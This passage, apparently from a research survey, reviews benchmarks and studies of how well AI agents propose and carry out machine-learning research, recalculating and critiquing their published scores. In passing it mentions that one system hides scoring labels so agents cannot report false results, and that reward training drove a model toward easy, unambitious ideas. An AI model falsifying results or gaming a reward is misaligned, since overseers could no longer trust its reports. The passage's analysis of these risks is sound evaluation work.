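Agents got high scores in the speedrun without inventing a fundamentally new method. Several benchmarks also use an objective score but are meant to require more than tuning. They either pose harder problems or limit what the agent may change.

### Competitions from machine-learning conferences

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) built the seven tasks in *MLRC-Bench* from competitions held at conferences and workshops between 2022 and 2024. They chose only competitions that called for a new method, couldn't be solved with standard algorithms or prompt engineering, and had public starter code, data splits and scoring procedures. They left out competitions that newer models had largely solved. The tasks include predicting rainfall from satellite images, merging specialised language models into one, and making a trained model forget part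 of its training data ("machine unlearning").

The agent starts from a working baseline and may edit only the folder that holds the methods. It gets five hours and 50 steps (twice that for the rainfall task) and never sees the test data. The evaluators run the version that did best on the development data on the test set. They give each agent eight attempts per task and report the best one, which somewhat overstates the agent's typical performance.

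The score is the fraction of the gap closed between the baseline and the top human entry. On rainfall prediction, for example, GPT-4o improved on the baseline by 100.8% and the top human entry improved on it by 212.0%. If the baseline scored b, the agent scored 2.008b and the human entry 3.120b, so the agent closed

(2.008b − b) / (3.120b − b) = 1.008 / 2.120 ≈ 0.475,

or 47.5% of the gap. It doubled the baseline's score and still got less than halfway. On product recommendation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 12.3% improvement closed only 3.0% of the gap, because the top human entry had improved on the baseline by 412.6%.

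The best agent overall used gemini-exp-1206, which Google later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro. It closed 9.3% of the gap on average, and about two-thirds of that came from the rainfall task. GPT-4o's 47.5% was the highest score any agent got on any task. Zhang and colleagues think it did so well because variants of U-Net, a standard image-processing network, are easy to find online. GPT-4o therefore probably got this score with an existing method, although the benchmark is meant to reward new ones.

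One extreme score can also greatly change an average over seven tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −5.2% because it scored −94.7% on machine unlearning. Over the other six tasks it averaged 9.7%, about the same as Gemini's 9.9%. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

### What ideas from people and other models added

To find out whether the agents lacked good ideas, Zhang and colleagues gave some GPT-4o agents ideas from published papers and top competitors' reports. Others got ideas from a system in which OpenAI's o1 reads the literature and proposes methods. The human ideas seemed to lower the agents' main score, while the model's ideas seemed to raise it.

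That ranking depends on one or two tasks. Recalculating the averages from the published scores for each task gives:

| Average gap closed by GPT-4o | No idea supplied | Human idea | Idea from o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks | 5.4% | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Without rainfall | −1.6% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Without rainfall and unlearning | 1.7% | 1.1% | −0.3% |

On a different measure, human ideas helped agents more than o1's ideas did. This measure is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, where success means closing at least 5% of the gap. It ignores the size of a success, so one very good rainfall run can't dominate it. There was no clear difference between trying one idea eight times and trying four ideas twice each.

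These agents often couldn't produce the working code that even a good idea needs. In the runs examined, the Gemini agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met while executing code. It also spent very few steps analysing the problem or generating ideas before it started implementing.

Some failures came from the proposed idea. In the model-merging task, an agent running o3-mini replaced the mean of the models' parameters with the median and did slightly worse than the baseline. There were only two models, and the usual median of two numbers is their mean, so the proposal changed nothing, and the small difference probably came from how the code computed the median. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a median is less stable when there are few models.

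To test whether a language model can recognise a promising method, the team also had o1 rate the innovativeness of each agent's method from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the measured results. The rank correlation was −0.06, effectively zero. Most of the measured gains were tiny, so their order may have been partly noise, but the ratings could not replace running the experiment.

### Improving one component

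*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restricts what an agent can change much more tightly. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent must produce a better version of one part of a machine-learning system, such as an optimizer or a training objective. The agent sees complete code for at least three strong human methods. It can't alter shared settings such as the batch size, and the evaluator rejects any model with too many parameters.

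The researchers made each editable region just large enough to fit every established strong method for the problem. They then implemented those methods inside it and rejected the task setup if the results didn't match the published ones. A low score therefore can't be due to rules that prevented the agent from writing a good method. An agent could have roughly matched the best human method by copying it, so an agent that scores lower has produced something worse than a method it had already been shown.

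On each measure, the worst human method scores 0, the best scores 50, and the theoretical maximum, where there is one, scores 100. The researchers test each method in at least three settings and combine the results with a geometric mean, which penalises methods that work in only some of them. A method scoring 60, 60 and 10 has an ordinary average of 43 but a geometric mean of 33. The best human methods average 42.6 instead of 50, partly because different methods win in different settings.

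In the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Each agent could test its work only three times, but this feedback raised their scores by about eight points from first attempts of 28.1, 26.5 and 19.5. At least one agent beat the human average in four of the 12 research areas, by margins ranging from 0.1 points in language models to 8.8 in optimization, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 against 41.3. Lyu and colleagues describe agents as far from reliably surpassing human methods, which is a fair summary of the averages, but results varied widely between areas.

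The team also compared a prompt that asked for a new method with one that asked for engineering improvements. Weaker models did better when asked for engineering improvements. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both prompts, which could mean that they invent as well as they tune or that they do much the same thing either way. Expert reviewers mostly found recombined pieces of the supplied methods, presented as new. Really new components were rare, and the submissions usually didn't explain why they should help. Opus 4.6, which scored highest, favoured careful tuning.

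Further experiments make simple explanations less likely. Web search, detailed derivations from the original papers and background theory helped modestly, but no more than ordinary iteration did. Letting agents edit more of the code didn't help, because they used it to make irrelevant changes. More attempts helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off, and its scores on a harder deep-learning task stayed below the human level.

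One experiment tested research judgment more directly. Agents working on five language-model tasks got one final full-size training run instead of three, plus the compute that the other two would have used. They could use that compute for smaller models or shorter runs, as researchers do when full runs need a lot of compute. Only GPT-5.4 did better than with three full runs, and it used little of the compute budget. Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did worse. The agents seem to have been bad at choosing informative small experiments, but no human researchers were tested with the same budget, and results from small models can mislead people too.

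### Broad and narrow search

A poor result could also come from the way an agent searches. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on eight research problems, including privacy, fairness and learning from unlabelled images. The AI Scientist tries many ideas in parallel, and AIDE searches a branching tree of solutions. The researchers told Claude Code to keep refining one line of work. The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on four of the eight tasks. Runs with more varied code tended to do better on five tasks, although some of these correlations were statistically weak.

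Zou and colleagues concluded that broad exploration was more productive, but the comparison was seriously confounded by how many steps each agent completed. Claude Code completed only 7% of its 100 steps on average, often because it ended the run itself. AIDE completed between 54% and 69%, partly because its cloud service failed. The AI Scientist completed every step, which may explain much of its advantage.

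The later version, *FML-bench* by Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), is a much better controlled test. It has 18 tasks, and all six agents ran GPT-5.4 with the same code editor and the same limit of 100 steps. The score is the improvement over the baseline divided by the range between the worst and best possible results.

The advantage of broad search mostly disappeared. Karpathy's autoresearch, a simple hill-climber, averaged 0.192, and the second version of The AI Scientist, which uses an elaborate tree search, averaged 0.193. The other four agents scored between 0.132 and 0.178. The number of kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its result (0.01). Runs that improved early tended to finish higher.

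Zou and colleagues think the best strategy depends on how often small changes improve the score. Narrow search makes quick gains when many changes help, but it gets stuck when most fail because it discards anything that isn't immediately better. When they grouped the tasks this way, autoresearch ranked first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare.

The team then built an agent that starts with narrow search and branches out when progress stalls, and it averaged 0.208. Its lead is small, and the team designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs a test on new ones. The result bears on Kirgis and colleagues' argument that agents can't reach good hypotheses by hill-climbing, because this agent benefited from a simple human-written rule for when to stop climbing, without needing better judgment of its own.

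### Published records and newer results

AIRS-Bench compares agents' results with the best published ones. According to *AI Research Preference Models*, the benchmark has 20 tasks taken from papers in fields such as language modelling, mathematics and bioinformatics. The agent gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours on an H200 GPU, but no baseline code.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report that their agent beat the published human record on six of the 20 tasks. Their system keeps a population of solutions and has several agents modify them in parallel. It hides the scoring labels from the agents, so they can't raise their scores by reporting false results.

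Beating a record on six tasks is a much better result than closing 9.3% of a gap, but it doesn't have to involve a new method. In their survey of benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues class AIRS-Bench as one that doesn't require one. For example, an agent might beat an older paper's result by combining several known models.

By October 2026, researchers were training models on this kind of work. *MLExpert* (2026) uses 12 tasks from a smaller version of MLS-Bench to compare a model before and after such training. The reward rose from 0.14 to 0.43 on one reinforcement-learning task and from 0.44 to 0.53 on clustering, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 on predicting the effects of protein mutations.

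Such gains will get harder to interpret as benchmark tasks become training material. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) uses all 30 tasks in the smaller benchmark to test models that judge ideas before an agent runs them. The paper discloses that some of those tasks had also supplied training data for the judging models. A good score on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence that the models can judge ideas for unfamiliar problems.

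### What a low score can show

An agent can score badly because it had no good idea, because it implemented a good idea badly, or because the human result it is compared with took far more work than the agent was allowed. The benchmarks differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

| Benchmark | No good idea | Good idea, bad implementation | More human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench | Partly tested by supplying human ideas | Not ruled out; the Gemini agent fixed few of its errors | Not ruled out |
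| MLS-Bench | Not ruled out; experts found few new components | Less likely, because agents start from working code for strong methods | Not ruled out |
| FML-bench, 2026 version | Not ruled out | Not ruled out, but a shared editor makes it a less likely cause of differences between agents | Not relevant, since no human entry sets the scale |
| AIRS-Bench | Not ruled out | Not ruled out; agents write all the code | Not ruled out |

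The extra time humans get is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss. Competition teams typically have weeks or months, and the top entry is the best of many. The human methods in MLS-Bench are published research, while an agent gets three tests. The experts in METR's RE-Bench overtook the agents only when they had more time.

It would be useful to test a skilled researcher on MLRC-Bench with the same baseline, five hours and hidden test as the agent. If that person also closed only about 10% of the gap, the benchmark scores would mostly reflect the time limit. Lyu and colleagues found that results levelled off with extra attempts, which suggests that time isn't the whole explanation, but they tested only one model that way, and a person might use the extra time differently.

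## What happens to model-proposed ideas when they are carried out

A group at Stanford University had skilled people carry out research proposals so that it could distinguish bad ideas from bad code. In an ideation study, experts rated proposals from a language model and from human researchers. In a later execution study, researchers turned some of those proposals into finished projects. The two findings that Kanke recounts in *rTaste* come from these studies.

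### Proposals judged on paper

For the ideation study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each. Every proposal had to concern prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model without retraining it. Such projects need little hardware, so other people could carry them out later. Each researcher picked one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same mix of topics.

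The agent retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Removing near-duplicates left about 200. The agent then ranked these in a tournament in which Claude chose the better of two proposals. In a test on pairs of real conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, Claude picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time.

The team compared the human proposals with two sets of proposals from the agent: the 49 it had ranked highest and 49 that the first author had chosen by hand. Seventeen proposals were in both sets. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the agent had written them.

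| Average score per idea | Human | Model, ranked by the agent | Model, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of model proposals scored significantly higher on novelty, whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in overall score were not significant when the team counted each idea as one data point.

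The model's proposals were compared with fairly ordinary human ideas, which probably weren't the writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in around the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues had half of the reviewers pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers of full conference papers agree 66% to 72% of the time on the same measure. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and barely with feasibility (0.10), so a proposal could score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

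Novelty ratings also depend on how hard a reviewer looks for earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without giving credit.

### A hundred hours on each idea

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. The researchers chose their topics, and the team gave each of them a random idea from those topics without revealing its source. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not substantially change the proposed method. Each researcher handed in code and a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers scored the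 projects, also without knowing the ideas' sources.

| Average score per idea | Human: proposal | Human: project | Model: proposal | Model: project | Extra fall for model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

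The last column is the difference between the two ideation–execution gaps. For the overall score, it is

(5.38 − 3.41) − (4.60 − 3.97) ≈ 1.35.

All four differences are statistically significant. Comparing each idea with itself removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas that would otherwise hide the effect in a sample of 43.

The model's ideas ended with lower scores than the human ones on all four measures, but the differences are not significant when each idea counts as one data point. For the overall score, the p-value is 0.175 after correction for multiple tests, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, human ideas lead significantly on every measure except novelty. However, the four or five reviews of one project aren't independent, since a method that fails will disappoint all of its reviewers. Counting by idea is therefore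 safer, and it shows that the model's ideas lost their lead but not whether they ended up worse.

The average project in either group would have been rejected from a major conference. On the reviewers' scale, 3 means a clear rejection and 4 means a rejection for work that is "ok but not good enough".

### Why the model's ideas lost more

Si and colleagues first checked whether the people carrying out the model's ideas had damaged them by making changes. These people made about as many changes to model ideas (3.1 on average) as to human ones (2.9), and nearly all were routine. One was needed because a model proposal called for a dataset that didn't exist. Reviewers found the projects from both sources equally faithful to the original plans and gave their code the same average score.

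In six projects, all based on the model's ideas, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One proposal would have had native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. In the finished project, a language model rated the answers instead, and a reviewer listed this as a weakness.

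Leaving out these six ideas changes the extra fall in the overall score only from 1.35 to 1.38, so the lost human evaluations can't be the main cause. They do point to a planning weakness, because the agent, like the human writers, was told to propose something feasible within three months.

The team's other explanation is that reviewers with no results to look at often assumed a method would work. One reviewer wrote that a model's proposal for reducing social bias would be "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference" if its experiments succeeded. The finished project received an average overall score of 4.0. Once there were results, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high running costs that nobody had raised before.

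This explains why scores might fall, but not why they fell so much further for the model's ideas. Reviewers had no results for the human proposals either, yet their expectations were about right. They expected an effectiveness of 4.83 and later found 4.78. For the model's ideas, they expected 6.00 and found 4.13. Something about the model's proposals must have made reviewers too optimistic.

The way the agent chose its proposals may be part of the reason. It used an imperfect judge to pick the most promising of 200 ideas, which tends to favour ideas that look better than they are. The human writers each submitted a single idea, so theirs were not selected this way. If this explanation is right, a better judge would narrow the gap even if the model's ideas stayed the same.

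The drop in novelty is harder to explain, since the methods didn't change. Reviewers who see poor results may mark a project down on everything, which would fit the close correlation (0.81) between changes in a project's novelty score and changes in its overall score. A finished paper may also make overlap with earlier work easier to spot, which would fit what Gupta and Pruthi's experts found when they looked for it.

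Proposal scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would succeed. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but o1's ratings of methods in MLRC-Bench predicted success no better.

### Regression to the mean

One statistical objection is that proposal scores are partly luck, because they depend on which reviewers an idea happens to get. If the Stanford team had chosen the highest-scoring proposals to carry out, many would have been proposals that drew generous reviewers, and their scores would have dropped on a second review whatever the results were.

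The team assigned ideas at random within each topic, not by score. The sample's average scores could still differ by chance from those in the full ideation study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.60 before execution, slightly below the 4.69 average for all 49 human proposals. The 24 model ideas averaged 5.38, close to the 5.32 average for the model proposals chosen by a person but well above the 4.83 average for those ranked by the agent.

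The harshest correction treats every departure from the group average as luck and puts the group averages in place of the starting scores. If all the executed model ideas came from the set chosen by a person, the extra fall is

(5.32 − 3.41) − (4.69 − 3.97) = 1.19.

If they all came from the set ranked by the agent, it is

(4.83 − 3.41) − (4.69 − 3.97) = 0.70.

Regression to the mean could therefore account for between about an eighth and about half of the original 1.35. It is unlikely to explain all of it, but an extra fall of only 0.70 might not be statistically significant in a study of 43 projects, so the true gap could be much smaller than 1.35.

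Dropouts may also have affected the starting scores. Of the 66 researchers who signed up, 23 didn't finish. Only one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest cited personal reasons. Still, people may find it easier to make time for a project that excites them, which would leave more high-scoring ideas in the final sample.

### How far the result extends

All of the ideas were about prompting, and projects that involve training models or collecting large datasets might turn out differently. The model dates from June 2024. Different groups of people reviewed the work before and after execution, using slightly different forms, so a 5 for a proposal may not mean the same as a 5 for a paper. But this affects both sources alike, so it can't easily explain why scores for the model's ideas fell further.

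These ideas fared worse once carried out, even though experienced people did the work. This is evidence that execution is not the only thing holding AI research back, at least for a 2024 model. The result doesn't show whether the gap is closing. Finding out would require repeating the study with a current model, which would take about 100 hours of skilled work per idea.

### Searching with real results

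If reviewers can't tell which ideas will work, another option is to run them all. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model proposes ideas in batches, a language model writes the code for each one, and a GPU cluster runs the experiments. The results go into the prompt for the next batch. At first, half of each new batch consists of variations on ideas that beat the baseline, and the other half must differ from earlier ideas. The share of variations grows as the search goes on.

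The team tried this on two problems with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, each of which wrote the code for its own ideas. One problem was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The other was training a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve maths problems, starting from GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Over ten rounds, each model proposed 800 ideas for the speedrun and 500 for the maths problem.

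| Problem | Baseline | Best result from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Speedrun (training time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result on the maths problem came from students in a Stanford graduate course who had the same task and training time, so it is a fairly modest target. The speedrun record is a much harder target. The search produced a 1.8-fold speed-up, compared with the 17-fold speed-up people had achieved.

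Tuning contributed a lot to the winning maths recipe. Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler version of the training rule worked better in this setup, then adjusted its settings in later rounds. Among the ideas that the team classed as new algorithms, the best result was 67.4%.

The most interesting result for the ideation–execution gap is that the average idea made performance worse. On the maths problem, new algorithms from each of the three models, all leading models at the end of 2025, averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, which is worse than the unchanged baseline. The search succeeded because it could try hundreds of ideas and keep the few that helped.

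The models learned something from the results. On the speedrun, GPT-5 did clearly better when it saw earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas without them. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over more rounds.

Si and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, to propose better ideas by using the experimental results as a reward. On the maths problem, the average score of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. The score of the best idea in each round, which matters far more for research than the average, did not clearly improve.

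During training on the speedrun, the model increasingly proposed versions of two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas per round at the start and 119 by the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning crashed more often, and those that crashed received no reward. The team suspects that this taught the model to reason less and propose things that were easy to code. Training encouraged these dull ideas even though the reward was a real experimental result. This complicates the suggestion by Kirgis and colleagues that agents could improve quickly if developers found a reliable reward for good research.

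An idea's score in an automated experiment depends on the model that writes the code as well as on the idea itself. On the maths problem, 84% of Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote it. A good but complicated idea can score zero because the coding model couldn't implement it. The team also didn't test whether its winning recipes would help larger models or work on other data.

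### What models propose and what researchers publish

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' proposals with the research that people went on to do. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how closely these matched the papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

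To compare ideas, the team breaks each one into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model decides which parts of two ideas match, and rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part gets a weight of −log₂ p, so the weight is 1 if half of the papers match and 4 if one in sixteen does.

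Human papers also seldom match one another. In machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, they score about 14% against each other. With the human score in each area set to 100%, the agents averaged 18% for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents are better at identifying what to work on than at working out how to pursue it. This is still a weakness in choosing a direction, but a narrower one than being unable to identify which problems matter.

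Similarity to what researchers did is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, because a proposal that nobody pursued might be an overlooked opportunity. The team had experts review proposals and papers without knowing the source, and the proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings. This is some evidence that they were weaker ideas, but the execution study gives reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas. The comparison also favours people, because researchers tend to publish the projects that worked and drop the others.

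The results for individual models give another reason to doubt that the idea-matching score measures the quality of their judgment. In machine-learning systems, the best score for Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, was 5.95%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, reached only 2.32%, even though it might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. It seems unlikely that models have become worse at this.

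Models also tend to propose the same kind of idea repeatedly. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models a few of the earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked them to propose something new. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones.

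The individual ideas were often respectable. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about as specific as the human ones in identifying what was holding a method back (2.60 against 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3). The setup may exaggerate the difference between model and human ideas, because the prompt gave the models a small set of papers and told them to look for gaps across it, which makes ideas that combine the papers more likely. The human researchers had started from a problem that bothered them, and Chen and colleagues reconstructed the list of earlier works afterwards.

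## Giving agents the idea or the plan

The Stanford execution study had skilled people carry out models' ideas. The hint condition does roughly the opposite, giving an agent an idea that researchers already know works, to test whether the agent had been limited by its choice of idea or by its execution.

### Two plans and two implementers

A hint experiment changes the idea and keeps the implementer the same. A complete experiment would vary both:

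| | Weaker implementer | Stronger implementer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker plan | A | B |
| Stronger plan | C | D |

Each letter stands for an average score. The plan effect is what the better plan adds, which is C − A for the weaker implementer and D − B for the stronger one. The implementer effect is what the better implementer adds, which is B − A with the weaker plan and D − C with the stronger one. The interaction is the difference between the two plan effects:

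interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

A positive interaction means a good plan helps a good implementer more than a weak one. If the interaction is large, no single number can measure how much of a performance gap comes from choosing the plan and how much from executing it.

Giving an agent a published idea can fail to reveal that its own idea was bad, because an agent that executes poorly gains little from a better one. Suppose an agent scores 20 with its own idea and 25 with a published one, while the researchers who published it scored 80. The agent's gain of only 5 points suggests that execution is the obstacle. But if those researchers had scored only 30 with the agent's idea, the published idea would have been worth 50 points to them, so the agent's idea was a problem too.

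Hint experiments usually provide results for agents carrying out their own ideas and for agents carrying out human ideas. The original paper provides the result for people carrying out human ideas. Few experiments measure how well agents' ideas work when people carry them out, because that requires paying skilled people to do the work, as the Stanford group did.

### Hints in ResearchGym

Garikaparthi and colleagues based the tasks in *ResearchGym* on five papers, chosen from 1,387 that major conferences had highlighted in 2025. The tasks are to teach an image classifier new categories without erasing old ones ("continual learning"), split materials-science text into tokens, match images with captions, explain predictions about time series, and train a reinforcement-learning agent partly on synthetic experience. They are divided into 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to a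 different dataset or setting.

The agent, running GPT-5, had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model calls. It could search the web, except for pages about the five papers. In 15 runs, three per task, it beat the best older method once and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

The agent succeeded only once, on time-series explanation. It used a different method from the paper's, which had been withheld from it, and scored 0.589 on one main measure, compared with 0.463 for the paper's method. It did worse than the older methods on the other main measure. So an agent can sometimes find a good direction on its own, though this one rarely did.

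The hints left out code and settings. On continual learning, the agent implemented the hinted idea faithfully and scored 0.89, compared with 0.90 for its best run without a hint. According to the paper's text, it finished 5 of 10 sub-tasks before time ran out, but the results table lists a completion rate of 17%.

These scores are the agent's result divided by the withheld method's result. Unlike the normalised score defined earlier, they don't subtract the baseline, so they make the agent's results look better than they are. The best older method for continual learning already scores 86.75 / 88.01 ≈ 0.99, so an agent that scores 0.90 would have done better by changing nothing.

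The comparison between 0.89 and 0.90 also sets a single hint run against the best of three ordinary runs. The average ordinary run is a fairer comparison:

| Task | Average of three ordinary runs | Single hint run |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Materials text | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Images and captions | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.64 | No valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.02 |
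| Average, counting no result as 0 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

In this comparison, the hint run did better on three tasks and worse on two, and the average share of sub-tasks completed rose from 26.5% to 56%. One run per task is far too few to show whether the hints helped, because ordinary runs of the same task varied greatly.

The hint runs do show that execution limited the agent. None of them matched the older methods on this scale, even though the agent knew the idea behind a better one. In the run on the reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but its data generator never worked and its average return was 71, against 3,395 for the best older method. The evidence supports the claim that execution held GPT-5 back, but not the stronger claim by Garikaparthi and colleagues that execution held it back more than ideas did.

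The newer GPT-5.2-Codex, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, averaged 0.62 without a hint, which was better than GPT-5 did with one. However, GPT-5.2-Codex had twice the time and money.

### When the right answer lowers the score

Hints had opposite effects on different kinds of work in *InnovatorBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025). Its 20 tasks come from 14 papers about language models. A score near 0 matches a simple baseline, and a score near 80 matches the source paper's own solution. The researchers estimate that an experienced person could earn about 80% of the score by following the hint. They tested hints only on Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest average score of four models when none had hints.

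| Kind of task | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a loss function | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing a reward | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Building a dataset | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering a dataset | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Adding to a dataset | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Building a scaffold | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

A loss function is the quantity that training is meant to minimise. A badly designed loss function or reward can ruin a training run, so a formula that works is valuable. On these tasks, the agent seems to have lacked ideas as well as skill.

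Agents can earn points more easily on data tasks, where a simple program that collects text on roughly the right topic gets some credit. Reproducing the published method may require training a model or running one over a large dataset, and a small mistake in those scripts can spoil the result. Wu and colleagues think the hints did harm because Claude gave up a crude method it could build and attempted a better one that was too hard for it to implement.

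The averages are uncertain because there are only about three tasks of each kind. But a fall from 22.7 to 1.0 is hard to explain by a lack of good ideas, since the agent had been given the answer.

### The same idea in different words

Whether a hint helps also depends on how someone writes it. On the 19 tasks in the speedrun benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average without hints. Averaging the published scores over five scaffolds gives these results for each hint format and for all three together:

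| Share of speed-up recovered | Pseudocode | Prose | Miniature paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

All three formats describe the same improvement, but o3-mini recovered twice as much of the speed-up from pseudocode as from prose. If the agents had lacked only the idea, the formats should have helped about equally. Pseudocode settles many details that prose leaves open, so part of o3-mini's difficulty was turning an idea into a precise specification. That step comes between choosing an approach and writing code, and a test that gives agents "the idea" may or may not also give them the specification.

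DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and broke the script. It did much better with all three hints, but o3-mini did worse with the extra text than with pseudocode alone.

More information could also hurt in other ways. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. With a guide that included worked examples, o3-mini achieved only 6% of that record's speed-up, down from 10% without the guide.

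In a further experiment, o3-mini had to build each record on its own earlier code instead of the human version. Even with every hint, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. Errors in execution can therefore make even good later ideas useless. The models in these experiments all date from early 2025, and agents have since beaten a human record in another version of the speedrun.

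### Advice about how to work

A hint can describe good working habits instead of a solution. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first compared how people and agents worked on the same seven Kaggle competitions. Codex, running the small model GPT-5.4-mini, made a major change of approach in 9% of its edits, compared with 25% for people. The top human competitors returned to an approach they had set aside in 9% of the versions where this was possible, while Codex did so once in all its runs.

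The researchers then wrote a planning prompt of about 1,000 tokens based on what people did. In it, they told the agent to test on several splits of the data, start combining models early and avoid tuning the same thing repeatedly. The agent also got a reminder every 30 minutes to check its work. The prompt didn't contain the key idea for any competition.

With 12 hours per run, scores improved in five competitions, and the changes in the other two were within the noise. Some of the gains were very large, partly because the ordinary runs had scored so poorly. In one competition, the score rose from 0.545 to 0.877 on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. Each condition had at most two runs, so the prompt may have prevented a few bad runs without making a typical run much better.

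To test whether the reminders alone had helped, Yan and colleagues kept them on the same schedule but removed the planning advice. They say this version did no better than the baseline in any competition, but their results table shows small gains in three. In one of these, the score rose from 0.771 to 0.796, compared with about 0.81 for the full prompt. The advice seems to have mattered most, since the reminders alone did almost nothing in the two competitions where the full prompt produced the largest relative gains.

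The agent adopted several of the habits named in the prompt, including combining models early, but it still didn't change direction as often as people did. It switched between kinds of work, such as preparing data and training models, in only 2.2% of steps, compared with 7.1% without the prompt and 13% to 14% for the human groups.

### Swapping plans between two agents

*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) fills in all four cells of the two-by-two table. Its tasks are to make predictions from industrial machine data, such as when a bearing will fail or how much capacity a battery has left. An agent gets data from some machines and has two hours to write a program that makes predictions for others. The score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that the program removes, averaged over 24 datasets.

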